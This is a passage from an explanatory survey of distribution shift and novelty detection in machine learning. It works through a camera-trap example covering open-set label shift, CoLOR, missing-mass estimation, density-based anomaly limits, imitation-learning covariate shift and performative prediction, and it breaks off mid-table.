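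They show that the shares can be worked out only under a condition they call *weak positivity*. There must be inputs that the new class never produces, and those inputs must be enough to tell the known classes apart. Formally, the matrix of P(x|y) for those inputs and the known classes must have full column rank, so two known classes need at least two such inputs.

The camera gives only two readings, so a new species must produce at least one of them to appear in the pictures. Weak positivity therefore cannot hold for wolverines or any other new species. The table lists some populations in which 57.2% of the animals look large, given that 90% of deer and 10% of foxes do.

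| Deer | Foxes | New species | Share of the new species that looks large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 41% | 0% | – |
| 54% | 36% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 46% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 57.2% |

The first row has no wolverines, and its share of deer is one percentage point lower than before. No number of unlabelled pictures could distinguish it from the second row, which is the true one. Under the novelty framework, the wolverines are an imperceptible novelty, so the two theories agree on this point. An ecologist who identifies the species can describe the change in either theory's terms, but nobody can discover it from the readings.

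A more informative camera could solve the problem. Garg and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is sufficient:

- **Separability:** the new class never looks like anything in the training data, and the training data are enough to tell the known classes apart. Suppose the camera also detects the pale stripe on a wolverine's side, and reports "striped" for every wolverine and for no other animal. Then 10% of the pictures are striped and 58% of the rest look large, which gives 54% deer, 36% foxes and 10% wolverines.
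- **Strong positivity:** each known class sometimes has an appearance that no other class has, including the new one. Suppose antlers are visible in 20% of deer pictures and a white tail tip in 50% of fox pictures. If 10.8% of the new pictures show antlers and 18% show a white tail tip, there are 54% deer and 36% foxes. The remaining 10% must be something else, even if most of its pictures could pass for a deer or a fox.

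Subtracting the separately estimated shares of the known classes from one gives the new class's share, but the errors accumulate when there are many known classes. PULSE, a method from Garg and colleagues, uses the separate estimates only for the relative sizes of the known classes. It resamples the old data to match those proportions, then trains a second classifier to separate the resampled data from the new data. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, handling every class separately recognised 99% of the new-class images but only 23% of the known ones. PULSE recognised 64% of the new-class images and 67% of the known ones.

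### When the known classes change their appearance

Deer shed their antlers in winter. If no antlers appear in the new pictures, the calculation above gives 0% deer, 36% foxes and 64% unknown animals. Wolverines still make up only 10%, and the estimate is wrong because P(x|deer) has changed, which open set label shift does not allow.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) study this more general problem in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*. They use *background shift* to mean any change in the joint distribution of the known classes, whether a covariate shift, a prior probability shift, a change in P(x|y), or a combination of these.

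Their Lemma 1 shows that strong positivity is no longer sufficient. The proof uses two known classes and four possible inputs, which we can think of as coat colours. In training, deer are brown except for a tiny fraction that are white, and foxes are red except for a tiny fraction that are grey. In use, half of the animals are grey and half are white. There are two explanations:

| | Grey animals | White animals |
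|---|---|---|
| First world | Deer and foxes | New species |
| Second world | New species | Deer and foxes |

The new species is never brown or red, so strong positivity holds in both worlds. Each world also has a rule that separates the new animals perfectly. But the labelled training data and the unlabelled new data have the same distributions in both worlds, so an algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. A detector that is wrong about 10% of the animals in one world is wrong about 90% in the other. Any algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least 50% in at least one of the two worlds.

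To avoid this, Chaudhari and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is *overlap*, meaning that every input the known classes produce in use was also possible in training. For example, deer can turn white in winter if white deer were possible in training, even if they were rare. The second is *separability*, meaning that some rule available to the learner separates the new class from the known ones without error. The known classes can still share inputs with each other. To exclude the example in Lemma 1, the rule must also separate the new class from the training data, which included both grey and white animals.

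Under these assumptions, an input is new exactly when training could not have produced it. This is close to the earlier translation of observation novelty into a claim about support, but it has no threshold. The method cannot find wolverines with the two-reading camera because neither of their sizes is new in this sense.

### How CoLOR looks for the new class

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones would still work under background shift. It would be certain that a picture of a wolverine was new, but never completely certain that a picture of a familiar animal was. With limited data, it may mainly learn to detect the background shift. If snow is rare in the old pictures and common in the new ones, recognising snow is an easy way to tell them apart, and a few wolverines have little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

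Chaudhari and colleagues therefore require their detector to flag a set share of the new data while flagging as little of the old data as possible. They study a simplified model with a linear classifier, more features than examples and a rare new class. They prove that, under certain conditions on the strength of the shift and of the new class, the ordinary classifier ranks a new-class input below a familiar one in more than half of pairs, while the constrained classifier ranks more than 90% of pairs correctly.

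The full method, CoLOR, does not need to know the share of the new class. It works as follows:

1. Split both the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data into a training part and a validation part.
2. Build a neural network with one shared representation of the input. Attach outputs for the known classes and ten novelty detectors, with target shares from 2% to 45%.
3. Train everything together. The class outputs learn from the old labels. Each novelty detector learns to flag its target share of the new data and as little as possible of the old data, with a penalty that adjusts during training if it misses the target.
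4. On the validation data, discard every detector that flags 1% or more of the old data. Keep the one that flags the most new data.

If a better camera makes wolverines easy to distinguish, a detector with a 5% target can meet its target by flagging half of them, and one with a 10% target can flag them all. One with a 15% target also has to flag some deer or foxes. Similar animals appear in the old data, so this detector will probably exceed the 1% limit. A detector can still wrongly flag familiar animals while staying within the limit. If white deer were 0.5% of the old pictures and become common in winter, it can flag them all.

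Chaudhari and colleagues tested CoLOR on three datasets:

- **SUN397** contains pictures of places. The known classes were types of indoor scene, such as shops and workplaces, and the new class was a type of natural outdoor scene. The background shift was a change in the mix of subtypes, such as bakeries among the shops.
- **CIFAR100** supplied aquatic mammals, flowers, fishes and birds as known classes. The mix of species within each group changed, and the new class came from another group.
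- **Amazon Reviews** contains product reviews. The known classes were product categories, the balance of positive and negative reviews changed, and the new class was another category.

The new class made up 7% of the new data on average for SUN397. The averages for the other two datasets were 7% and 16%, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the probability that a random new-class input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, so guessing would give 0.5. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if most of the flagged inputs are new. For this figure, guessing would give about the new class's share of the inputs.

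| Method | SUN397 | CIFAR100 | Amazon Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.33 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| Classifier for old versus new data | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.43 |
| uPU, which learns from known examples and unlabelled data | 0.76 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| PULSE | 0.73 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.21 |
| ARPL, which never uses the new data | 0.71 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.70 / 0.27 |

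CoLOR has the best average on every dataset, but its lead is convincing mainly on SUN397. On the other two, some of its leads are only a few hundredths, and results varied by much more than that across new classes and random splits. On a measure that combines recognising known classes with rejecting new ones, PULSE scored slightly higher than CoLOR on CIFAR100 (0.62 against 0.59).

On SUN397, background shift lowers uPU's score on the precision-recall measure from 1.00 to 0.21, that of the classifier for old versus new data from 1.00 to 0.54, and CoLOR's from 0.99 to 0.91. PULSE scores only 0.20 even without background shift, so most of its weakness on this dataset must have another cause.

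CoLOR's advantage was clearest when the new class was less than 20% of the new data, and the other methods quickly caught up above 30%. Below 1%, all the other methods failed. The assumptions are easier to meet on SUN397 than at many camera traps, since a forest and a bakery look much less alike than a wolverine and a fox. To check separability, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a classifier with the true labels and looked for nearly perfect scores. Scores on the reviews fell short of this standard, but CoLOR still outperformed the other methods there.

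### New features without new classes

Some of the shift literature also gives unfamiliar features a category of their own. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features that do not determine the label, such as the background of a picture. They divide the values of these features into those that occur in both training and use, and those that occur in only one. If p is the distribution in training, q is the distribution in use and z is a feature with finitely many values, their two measures are

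**Diversity shift** = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values that occur in only one of the two.

**Correlation shift** = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values that occur in both.

Suppose half the training pictures show grass and half show forest. If a fifth of the new pictures show snow, which is absent from training, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose instead that the backgrounds stay the same, but deer go from 80% to 40% of the animals on grass and from 40% to 80% of those in the forest. Deer still make up 60% of the animals overall, but the correlation shift is 0.4. A classifier that learned to associate grass with deer would do badly on the new pictures.

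To estimate the two measures for real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the training data from the test data, then compare the distributions of the features it uses. Most of the datasets they examined show mainly one kind of shift. Terra Incognita, a collection of camera-trap pictures, shows mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit and its colour reverses, shows mainly correlation shift. Most of the methods they tested for handling shift beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds.

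Diversity shift resembles novelty, but it also counts features that disappear. If the forest burns down and only grass remains, the diversity shift is 0.25, even though the new pictures contain nothing unfamiliar. Diversity shift is also a single number for the whole population, whereas Boult and colleagues' definitions apply to one state at a time. A familiar background that becomes more common, with the same mix of animals in front of it, adds nothing to either measure.

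Neither measure covers the wolverines, because Ye and colleagues assume that class frequencies stay the same and that the features that determine the label occur in both training and use. A new class violates the first assumption and usually the second.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues, who introduced open set recognition, took another approach, which does not involve the distribution in use. They were concerned with *open space risk*, the danger that a classifier will extend a known class far beyond its training examples, like the one that labelled a raccoon a dog. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (Wang, 2025) summarises it as the danger of confident predictions in parts of the feature space that the training data do not support. To measure it, we find what fraction of the region assigned to a known class lies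 far from the training examples.

Suppose the deer in training were between 130 and 190 cm long, and a classifier calls every animal over 120 cm a deer. If lengths go up to 300 cm and anything more than 10 cm outside the training range counts as open space, the region labelled "deer" is 180 cm wide and 100 cm of it is open space. The risk is therefore 100/180, or 0.56. If the classifier instead answers "deer" only between 120 and 200 cm and "unknown" above that, the risk falls to zero, but it no longer recognises a 210 cm stag as a deer.

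Open space risk uses the size of a region rather than its probability, so we don't have to guess which unknown animals will turn up or how often. But it depends on the scale. If we used body weight instead of length, and weight grew with the cube of length, the risk for the same classifier would be 0.75. Comparing the sizes of regions is equivalent to assuming that inputs are spread evenly along the chosen scale, so open space risk can also be written as a probability under an artificial uniform distribution. The choice of scale plays much the same role as the choice of dissimilarity function in a theory of novelty.

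Open space risk does not detect the wolverines either. Both of the original camera's readings occurred in training, so it has no open space, and its classifier has an open space risk of zero even though it misclassifies every wolverine.

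## Judging a single case and judging a population

The first wolverine to pass the camera is a world novelty, and an evaluator can establish this from that one animal and the experience record. Judging dataset shift means comparing two distributions, so in practice it takes a batch of images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested methods of detecting shift and noted that with a single new example the problem reduces to anomaly detection. Their tests compare whole batches and cannot determine whether any particular example is out of distribution.

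Novel cases can keep appearing while the distribution stays fixed, and the distribution can change a great deal without producing any novel cases.

### First sightings under a fixed distribution

Suppose another camera stands in a forest with a few common species and 80 rare ones. Each rare species appears in one image in 1,000, and nothing about the forest changes. After 1,000 images, the ecologist can expect to have seen about 51 of the rare species. The next 1,000 images will probably show about 19 of the remaining 29. If the dissimilarity function compares species, each of those 19 first sightings is a world novelty, even though the distribution has not changed.

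The ecologist doesn't know how many species are missing but can estimate how often they will turn up. The *missing mass* is the total probability of everything absent from the sample. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the problem of estimating it dates back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is

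missing mass ≈ (number of species seen exactly once) / (number of images).

If 30 species appear exactly once in 1,000 images, the estimate is 30/1,000, or 3%. About three of the next 100 images should show a species new to the record.

To see why this works, we can remove one image at random. The chance that its species is absent from the other 999 is 30 in 1,000, because 30 of the images show a species that appears only once in the sample. If the images are independent draws from one distribution, the next image has almost the same chance of showing a species absent from the sample.

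The estimate is fairly accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for n images. With 1,000 images, this is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. That worst case has hundreds of species that appear once. If only 30 species appear once, the error should be about one percentage point or less.

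Relative accuracy is harder to achieve, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution. For example, after the original camera has taken 1,000 pictures of deer and foxes, no species has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. But the data would almost certainly look the same if one animal in a million were a lynx.

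Images from real cameras also aren't independent, because a camera often takes several pictures of the same animal. If a lynx visits once and appears in five consecutive images, it doesn't count as a species seen once, so the estimate is too low. Counting visits instead of images mostly solves this.

A perfect novelty detector in the forest would therefore raise about three alarms per 100 images without any shift. But ten first sightings in 100 images would be good evidence that the mix of species had changed, because with a true rate of 3% this would happen only about once in 1,000 times.

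### How many images each change takes

The fall in the number of deer and the overlap in sizes are shifts without novelty, so the ecologist can notice them only by counting, not from any single image.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for detecting a change in a proportion:

N ≥ [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

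Here p₀ is the old proportion and p₁ is the new one. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real change. For a two-sided test with 5% significance and 80% power, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84.

When deer become rarer, the share of animals that look large falls from 0.58 to 0.26, a difference of 0.32. The required sample is N = ((1.96 × 0.494 + 0.84 × 0.439)/0.32)² = 17.4, or 18 images. When wolverines arrive, the share falls only from 0.58 to 0.572. This difference is 40 times smaller, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the ecologist needs about 30,000 images. A camera that records 50 animals a day would take 20 months to collect them.

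A single occurrence of an event that never happened before is enough to show a change, so the calculation is simpler. If the event now occurs in a share a of the images, the chance of seeing it at least once in n images is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If wolverines now appear in about 10% of the images, an expert who names the species in each one has about an 80% chance of finding a wolverine within 16 images.

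| Change | What the ecologist records | Share before | Share after | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer deer | Looks large | 58% | 26% | 18 |
| 2. Overlapping sizes | Looks large | 58% | 58% | No number is enough |
| 2. Overlapping sizes | Classifier is wrong, according to an expert | 10% | 46% | 8 |
| 3. Wolverines | Looks large | 58% | 57.2% | About 30,000 |
| 3. Wolverines | Is a wolverine, according to an expert | 0% | 10% | 16 |
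| 4. Blank images | Gives no reading | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 5. Disease | Looks large | 58% | 58% | No number is enough |
| 5. Disease | Is infected, according to a vet | 0% | 20% | 8 |
| 6. Software update | Classifier answers "unknown" | 0% | 42% | 3 |

The overlap in sizes leaves P(x) unchanged, so a better test on unlabelled images would not help. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports an evaluation in which a change in P(y|x) alone left every label-free measure exactly the same.

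The sample sizes depend on several assumptions:

- The ecologist knows the old proportion exactly. With an estimate from a sample of the same size, each sample would have to be about twice as large.
- The images are independent, and all of them come from after the change.
- The ecologist fixes the number of images in advance and tests once. Testing again after every new image would cause many more false alarms.
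- A bell curve is a good approximation to the number of large-looking animals. This is doubtful for small samples. An exact calculation for the fall in deer gives 18 images a power of only about 68%, and 21 images about 85%. NIST's correction for small samples also gives 21.

The single blank image is conclusive only because blank images never occurred before. If the camera had always produced one blank in 1,000, blank images would already be in the record, and a new one would not be an observation novelty. A complete lens failure would still be a large shift, and a run of blanks would quickly reveal it.

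### Testing batches of real images

A photograph contains thousands of numbers instead of one size reading, so there is no single proportion to compare. A *two-sample test* measures how different two batches are and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Rabanser and colleagues reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then compared the lists. The best approach overall was to take the probabilities that an existing classifier assigned to each class, test each class separately, and apply a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

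They tried this on small images of digits and objects, to which they added noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. Overall, the method detected 19% of these shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. When they removed some or all of one of the ten classes, it detected only 7% of the shifts from 100 images and 70% from 10,000. The difficulty also depends on the data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced some of these results. With 1,000 images, the best of its three tests detected missing classes 60% of the time for digits and 27% for objects.

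Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit such shifts better. The wolverines are a similar case, because they barely change the overall distribution of sizes, but anyone who can recognise a wolverine can detect the shift from a single one.

A statistically significant result isn't necessarily important. Their tests found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes slant slightly differently in the two sets. The shift did not harm the classifier's performance.

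The advantage of batches is clearest when the same shift is tested both in batches and one image at a time. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others showing the same kinds of scene. For one pair of collections, accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. One batch test detected that shift consistently from only 16 images, though others needed more. Detectors that scored each image separately scored a random shifted image higher than a random familiar one only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

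The deer camera example shows how both results can be true. Small-looking animals were 42% of the total before deer became rarer and 74% afterwards. If we score small-looking animals as more suspicious and split ties evenly, a random animal from after the change outscores one from before it 66% of the time. This score is a poor basis for judging one animal, but a couple of dozen are enough to reveal the shift.

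Scores for single cases can also serve as the raw material for a test of a population. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LOTTERY*, consider a monitor with a large stock of old data and only a few new examples. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn several scores from the old data alone. One is the average distance to the nearest old examples, which with a single neighbour is the same comparison as in the definition of world novelty.
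2. Standardise each score, average it over the new examples and square the result. Add up the results, giving more weight to scores that are stable on old data and respond to small alterations.
3. Mix the new examples with old ones held back for the purpose, draw many random batches of the same size, and check whether the real batch has an unusually high total.

With 100 ordinary photographs as old data, the method detected photographs altered to fool a classifier 81% of the time from two examples and 97% from four. The next best method detected them 15% of the time from two. Tian and colleagues combine several scores because no single score responds to every difference. For example, if a score were zero for every familiar reading, its average would stay at zero no matter how rare deer became.

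Prijatelj and colleagues also judged a population when their hypothesis test rejected both of the camera software's hypotheses after 100 images, although they call the result a novelty.

### Whether a novelty is just a point of low density

Someone who prefers to work with distributions might object that calling a state novel just means that its probability falls below a threshold. A state is novel if nothing in the record lies close to it. If the record is a random sample and dissimilarity is an ordinary distance, the absence of nearby recorded states suggests that states of this kind are improbable. We could then drop the dissimilarity function and flag any state whose probability is too low.

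The probability of any exact value of a continuous quantity, such as body length, is zero, so this proposal has to use *density*, the probability per unit of length. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that how we describe the points affects which ones have low density.

Suppose 2% of animals are weasels between 20 and 30 cm long, and 20% are deer between 150 and 200 cm. Suppose also that an animal's weight in kilograms is 20 times the cube of its length in metres. The weasels then weigh 0.16 to 0.54 kg and the deer 67.5 to 160 kg.

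| | Share of animals | Average density by length | Average density by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasels | 2% | 0.2% per cm | 5.3% per kg |
| Deer | 20% | 0.4% per cm | 0.2% per kg |

By length, the weasels are in the region of lower density. By weight, the deer are. The animals are the same, and either measurement can be calculated exactly from the other. In general, if z = f(x) is an invertible change of scale, then

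p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|,

so density falls where the new scale spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Replacing each length by its percentile gives every animal the same density, so none stands out. More generally, for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is a change of coordinates that makes the density at every point equal to s(x). In one dimension, integrating p(x)/s(x) gives this change of coordinates. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without altering the overall distribution. None of this depends on estimation errors, so a perfect model of the density would have the same problem.

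They conclude that density alone cannot define an anomaly. Unlike density, the probability of a whole region stays the same when the scale changes, since weasels are 2% of the animals whether we measure or weigh them, but someone has to choose the regions.

A dissimilarity function also needs a chosen representation. The earlier record contains a fox, a fawn and a doe with lengths of 70, 90 and 150 cm. A 180 cm stag differs from its closest match, the doe, by 30 cm, and a 45 cm polecat differs from the fox by only 25 cm, so the stag is more unusual if we compare differences in length. The polecat is more unusual if we compare ratios, because the fox is 1.56 times as long as the polecat, while the stag is only 1.2 times as long as the doe.

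Boult and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their pole-balancing example, where the ordinary distance between two world states depends on the choice of units. They instead compare what happens next in the two worlds after the same push from the same observed state. This ties dissimilarity to the task, but the comparison still combines positions with angles, so it probably depends partly on units too.

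The corresponding remedy for distributions is to divide the density of familiar animals by that of a *background distribution*, which represents what we expect anomalies to look like, and flag animals for which the ratio is low. This ratio is the same on every scale because the factor |dz/dx| cancels. Using a threshold on the density alone amounts to assuming a uniform background, the same hidden assumption as in open space risk. Le Lan and Dinh prefer the ratio because it makes the assumption explicit, though someone still has to supply the background.

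The argument about coordinates is a sound reason not to use density alone, but it doesn't make dissimilarity functions any more objective. A better answer to the objection is that novelty depends on the record. The first and second lynx are equally improbable under the true distribution, but only the first is novel by species. A threshold on the true probability would flag both or neither. A threshold on a density estimated from the record could flag only the first, but it would do so by comparing each lynx with the record.

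### What detectors can decide about one image

Most out-of-distribution detectors judge single images, using a classifier trained only on known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these detectors don't address whether an image comes from a different distribution. Some measure how far the classifier's internal features for the image are from those of the training images, and others measure how uncertain its prediction is among the known classes.

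Either measure can miss an obvious novelty. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a detector based on distance between features scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers can also give uncertain predictions for familiar images, for example when an image contains several objects. Across 14 larger models, detectors based on uncertainty that were set to accept 95% of familiar images missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

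Detection of unfamiliar images improves only slowly as models get larger. In a hard test with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model they tried, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect score. Modelling the density of the features more accurately can also make detection worse, since a density model they deliberately degraded detected unfamiliar images better.

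Part of the poor performance on some benchmarks comes from mistakes in how they were built. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data. Fixing this raised the detection score from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

Better benchmarks can't remove the theoretical limit, though. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is an unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. The unfamiliar inputs only need to fall mostly where the detector answers "familiar". The paper instead proposes testing whether an input lies outside the support of the inputs that the model can classify correctly. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that detection is learnable when the supports of the familiar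 and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the densities on one side are sufficiently smooth.

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is a reasonable aim for new classes, but it applies a question about populations to a single case, and sometimes even the best answer is weak. If half the deer camera's images come from before the fall in deer and half from after, the best possible rule assigns small-looking animals to the later period and is right 66% of the time. An ordinary fox looks the same in both periods. A novelty theory would correctly call it familiar, but that doesn't help anyone notice that deer have become rare.

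Even when a detector flags an unfamiliar image, it may not show what kind of change occurred. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated familiar photographs from altered photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. But their scores for the different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to whether a flagged image was a distorted view of a familiar object or something the classifier had never seen.

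## Describing changes when the system acts on its surroundings

So far, the deer camera's answers have not affected which animals pass it. The actions of a robot or a self-driving car, however, help determine what it observes next. The three categories of shift still apply, but the right category depends on which prediction we are describing, and the system can cause a shift through its own actions.

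### One change in gravity, several labels

A system that acts on its surroundings follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In CartPole, the pole-balancing simulation that Boult and colleagues used, the policy determines whether the system pushes the cart left or right at each step. If gravity becomes stronger, a tilted pole falls faster.

| Prediction | Input | Label | Effect of stronger gravity |
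|---|---|---|---|
| What happens next | State and push | Next state | Concept shift, because the same push now leads to a different state |
| Which push is best | State | Best push | Covariate shift, because the cart and pole pass through different states |
| How long an imperfect policy will keep the pole up | State | Time until it falls | Usually both |

The second row assumes that the best push from each state stays the same. The first row is a pure concept shift only if we compare the two worlds on the same list of states and pushes. In normal operation, the policy visits different states after the change, so the dynamics model's input distribution changes along with the distribution of labels given inputs. We therefore can't assign a change in gravity to a category until we name the input and the label.

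### When a policy causes its own shift

In *imitation learning*, a system learns a policy from records of an expert at work. The input is the state and the label is the expert's action. Once the learner takes over, its mistakes lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited. This changes P(x), the distribution of states, even though the expert would still do the same thing in each state and the rules of the world are the same. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues call this "feedback-driven covariate shift" in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021).

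One example is a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. A learner that relies on this pattern makes few errors on recorded drives. On the road, it brakes once by mistake, predicts from that action that it should brake again, and keeps braking.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Suppose ε is 0.1% and, in the worst case, the first mistake takes the learner to states where every later action is wrong too. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later states. Over 200 steps the averages are 18.8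 and 0.2, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of mistakes in the worst case.

Their remedy, DAgger, gets the expert's labels for the states that the learner actually visits:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the data, retrain, and repeat.

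The bound then becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. This is a large improvement if the expert can recover quickly, but no improvement if a single mistake can be unrecoverable, such as driving off a cliff. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a low error on demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot is in control.

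Asking an expert over and over takes a lot of the expert's time, so Spencer and colleagues look for cases where it is unnecessary. They divide how often the learner visits each state by how often the expert does, which gives the covariate weight from earlier. If this ratio never exceeds a constant C, plain imitation makes at most about CTε mistakes. With C = 5, this lowers the bound for 100 steps from 10 mistakes to 0.5. Training can reduce the error further by using a simulator to find which states the learner will visit. However, the weights and the policy depend on each other. If the expert never visits a state that the learner reaches, the ratio is infinite and the old demonstrations may not show how to recover.

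The novelty theories apply only in this last case. If the demonstrations serve as the experience record and contain nothing like a car on the grass verge, the learner's first trip onto the verge is a world novelty, even though the verge was always there. When the ratio is finite, the learner visits familiar states in new proportions.

The category of shift is a poor guide to the size of the harm. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the quadratic penalty is avoidable for a deterministic expert if the learner uses one policy at every step, can represent the expert's policy, and trains with a suitable loss function. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions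 are continuous, as in steering, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. More varied demonstrations can prevent it, and committing to several actions at a time helped in the paper's simulations.

Other researchers had blamed failures like the stuck brake on the learner mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that no hidden cause is needed to explain these failures, because the learner can observe every relevant variable in the tests and would find the right policy with enough data and a flexible enough model. They attribute the failures to ordinary covariate shift, which the learner makes worse.

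### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that cannot move or handle objects can still affect its data. Suppose the ecologist connects a feeder to the deer camera, and it releases food whenever the classifier outputs "deer". Animals that look large get fed and start to visit twice as often. For every 100 earlier visits there are now 158: 108 by large-looking deer, 8 by large-looking foxes, 6 by small-looking deer and 36 by small-looking foxes. The share of visits by large-looking animals has risen from 58% to 73.4%, while P(deer|large) and P(deer|small) are unchanged.

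These proportions and the covariate weights are the same as when the faulty trigger missed half of the small-looking animals. But this shift depends on the classifier. If the ecologist replaces the classifier with one that always outputs "fox", the feeder stays shut and the old proportions return.

The study of how using a model changes the data it encounters is called *performative prediction*. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the usual approach is to write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The goal is to minimise the model's average loss on D(θ) instead of on data from before the model was used.

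*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) sorts these effects into the familiar categories of dataset shift. A hospital triage system that alters which patients arrive causes a covariate shift if the same symptoms still indicate the same conditions. A model that predicts readmission causes a concept shift if its warnings lead staff to prevent some readmissions.

Retraining can fail in the second case. Suppose staff call every patient whose predicted risk of returning is above 30%, and a call halves that risk. Patients with a 40% risk get calls, and only 20% of them return. A model retrained on these results predicts 20%, so the calls stop and the rate goes back to 40%. No prediction for this group can be right, because any prediction above 30% leads to a rate of 20%, and any other leads to 40%.

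Adding a variable helps here, as it did with the recent smokers. The risk given both the patient's features and whether the patient gets a call is stable, at 20% with a call and 40% without. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies this kind of case, where a prediction affects only the outcome and a model can take the prediction as an input. But a single model gives identical patients identical predictions, so its records contain no outcomes for those patients under a different prediction.

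In practice, outside changes occur alongside those the system causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore combines the distribution the model causes with one that changes for other reasons, and lets their relative strength vary over time. The categories of shift apply to both parts, but they don't identify which part is responsible for a change. An ecologist who knows only that P(x) has changed can't tell whether to repair the trigger or disconnect the feeder.

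### A detectable change and a harmful one

Boult and colleagues used CartPole to test whether a novelty that an agent could notice also harms it. The world state includes gravity, the mass of the cart, the length and mass of the pole, the strength of each push, and any steady sideways force on the cart. The agent observes none of these. Its perceptual operator gives it only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

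Their dissimilarity function puts two worlds in the same observed state, applies the push that is best in the first world to both, and squares the difference between the next observed states. It then averages this value over the states that the agent meets in the second world. The result is the average squared prediction error of an agent that is adapted to the first world and has moved to the second. Two runs of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero even if the pole starts at different angles.

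The agent in the experiment simulates both pushes one step ahead and chooses the one that should bring the pole closer to upright. It is *non-adaptive*, so it goes on simulating the old world after the change. As expected, its prediction error grew as the push strength or the sideways force moved away from the value it assumed. The effect on its performance was very different:

| Change | Prediction error | Performance |
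|---|---|---|
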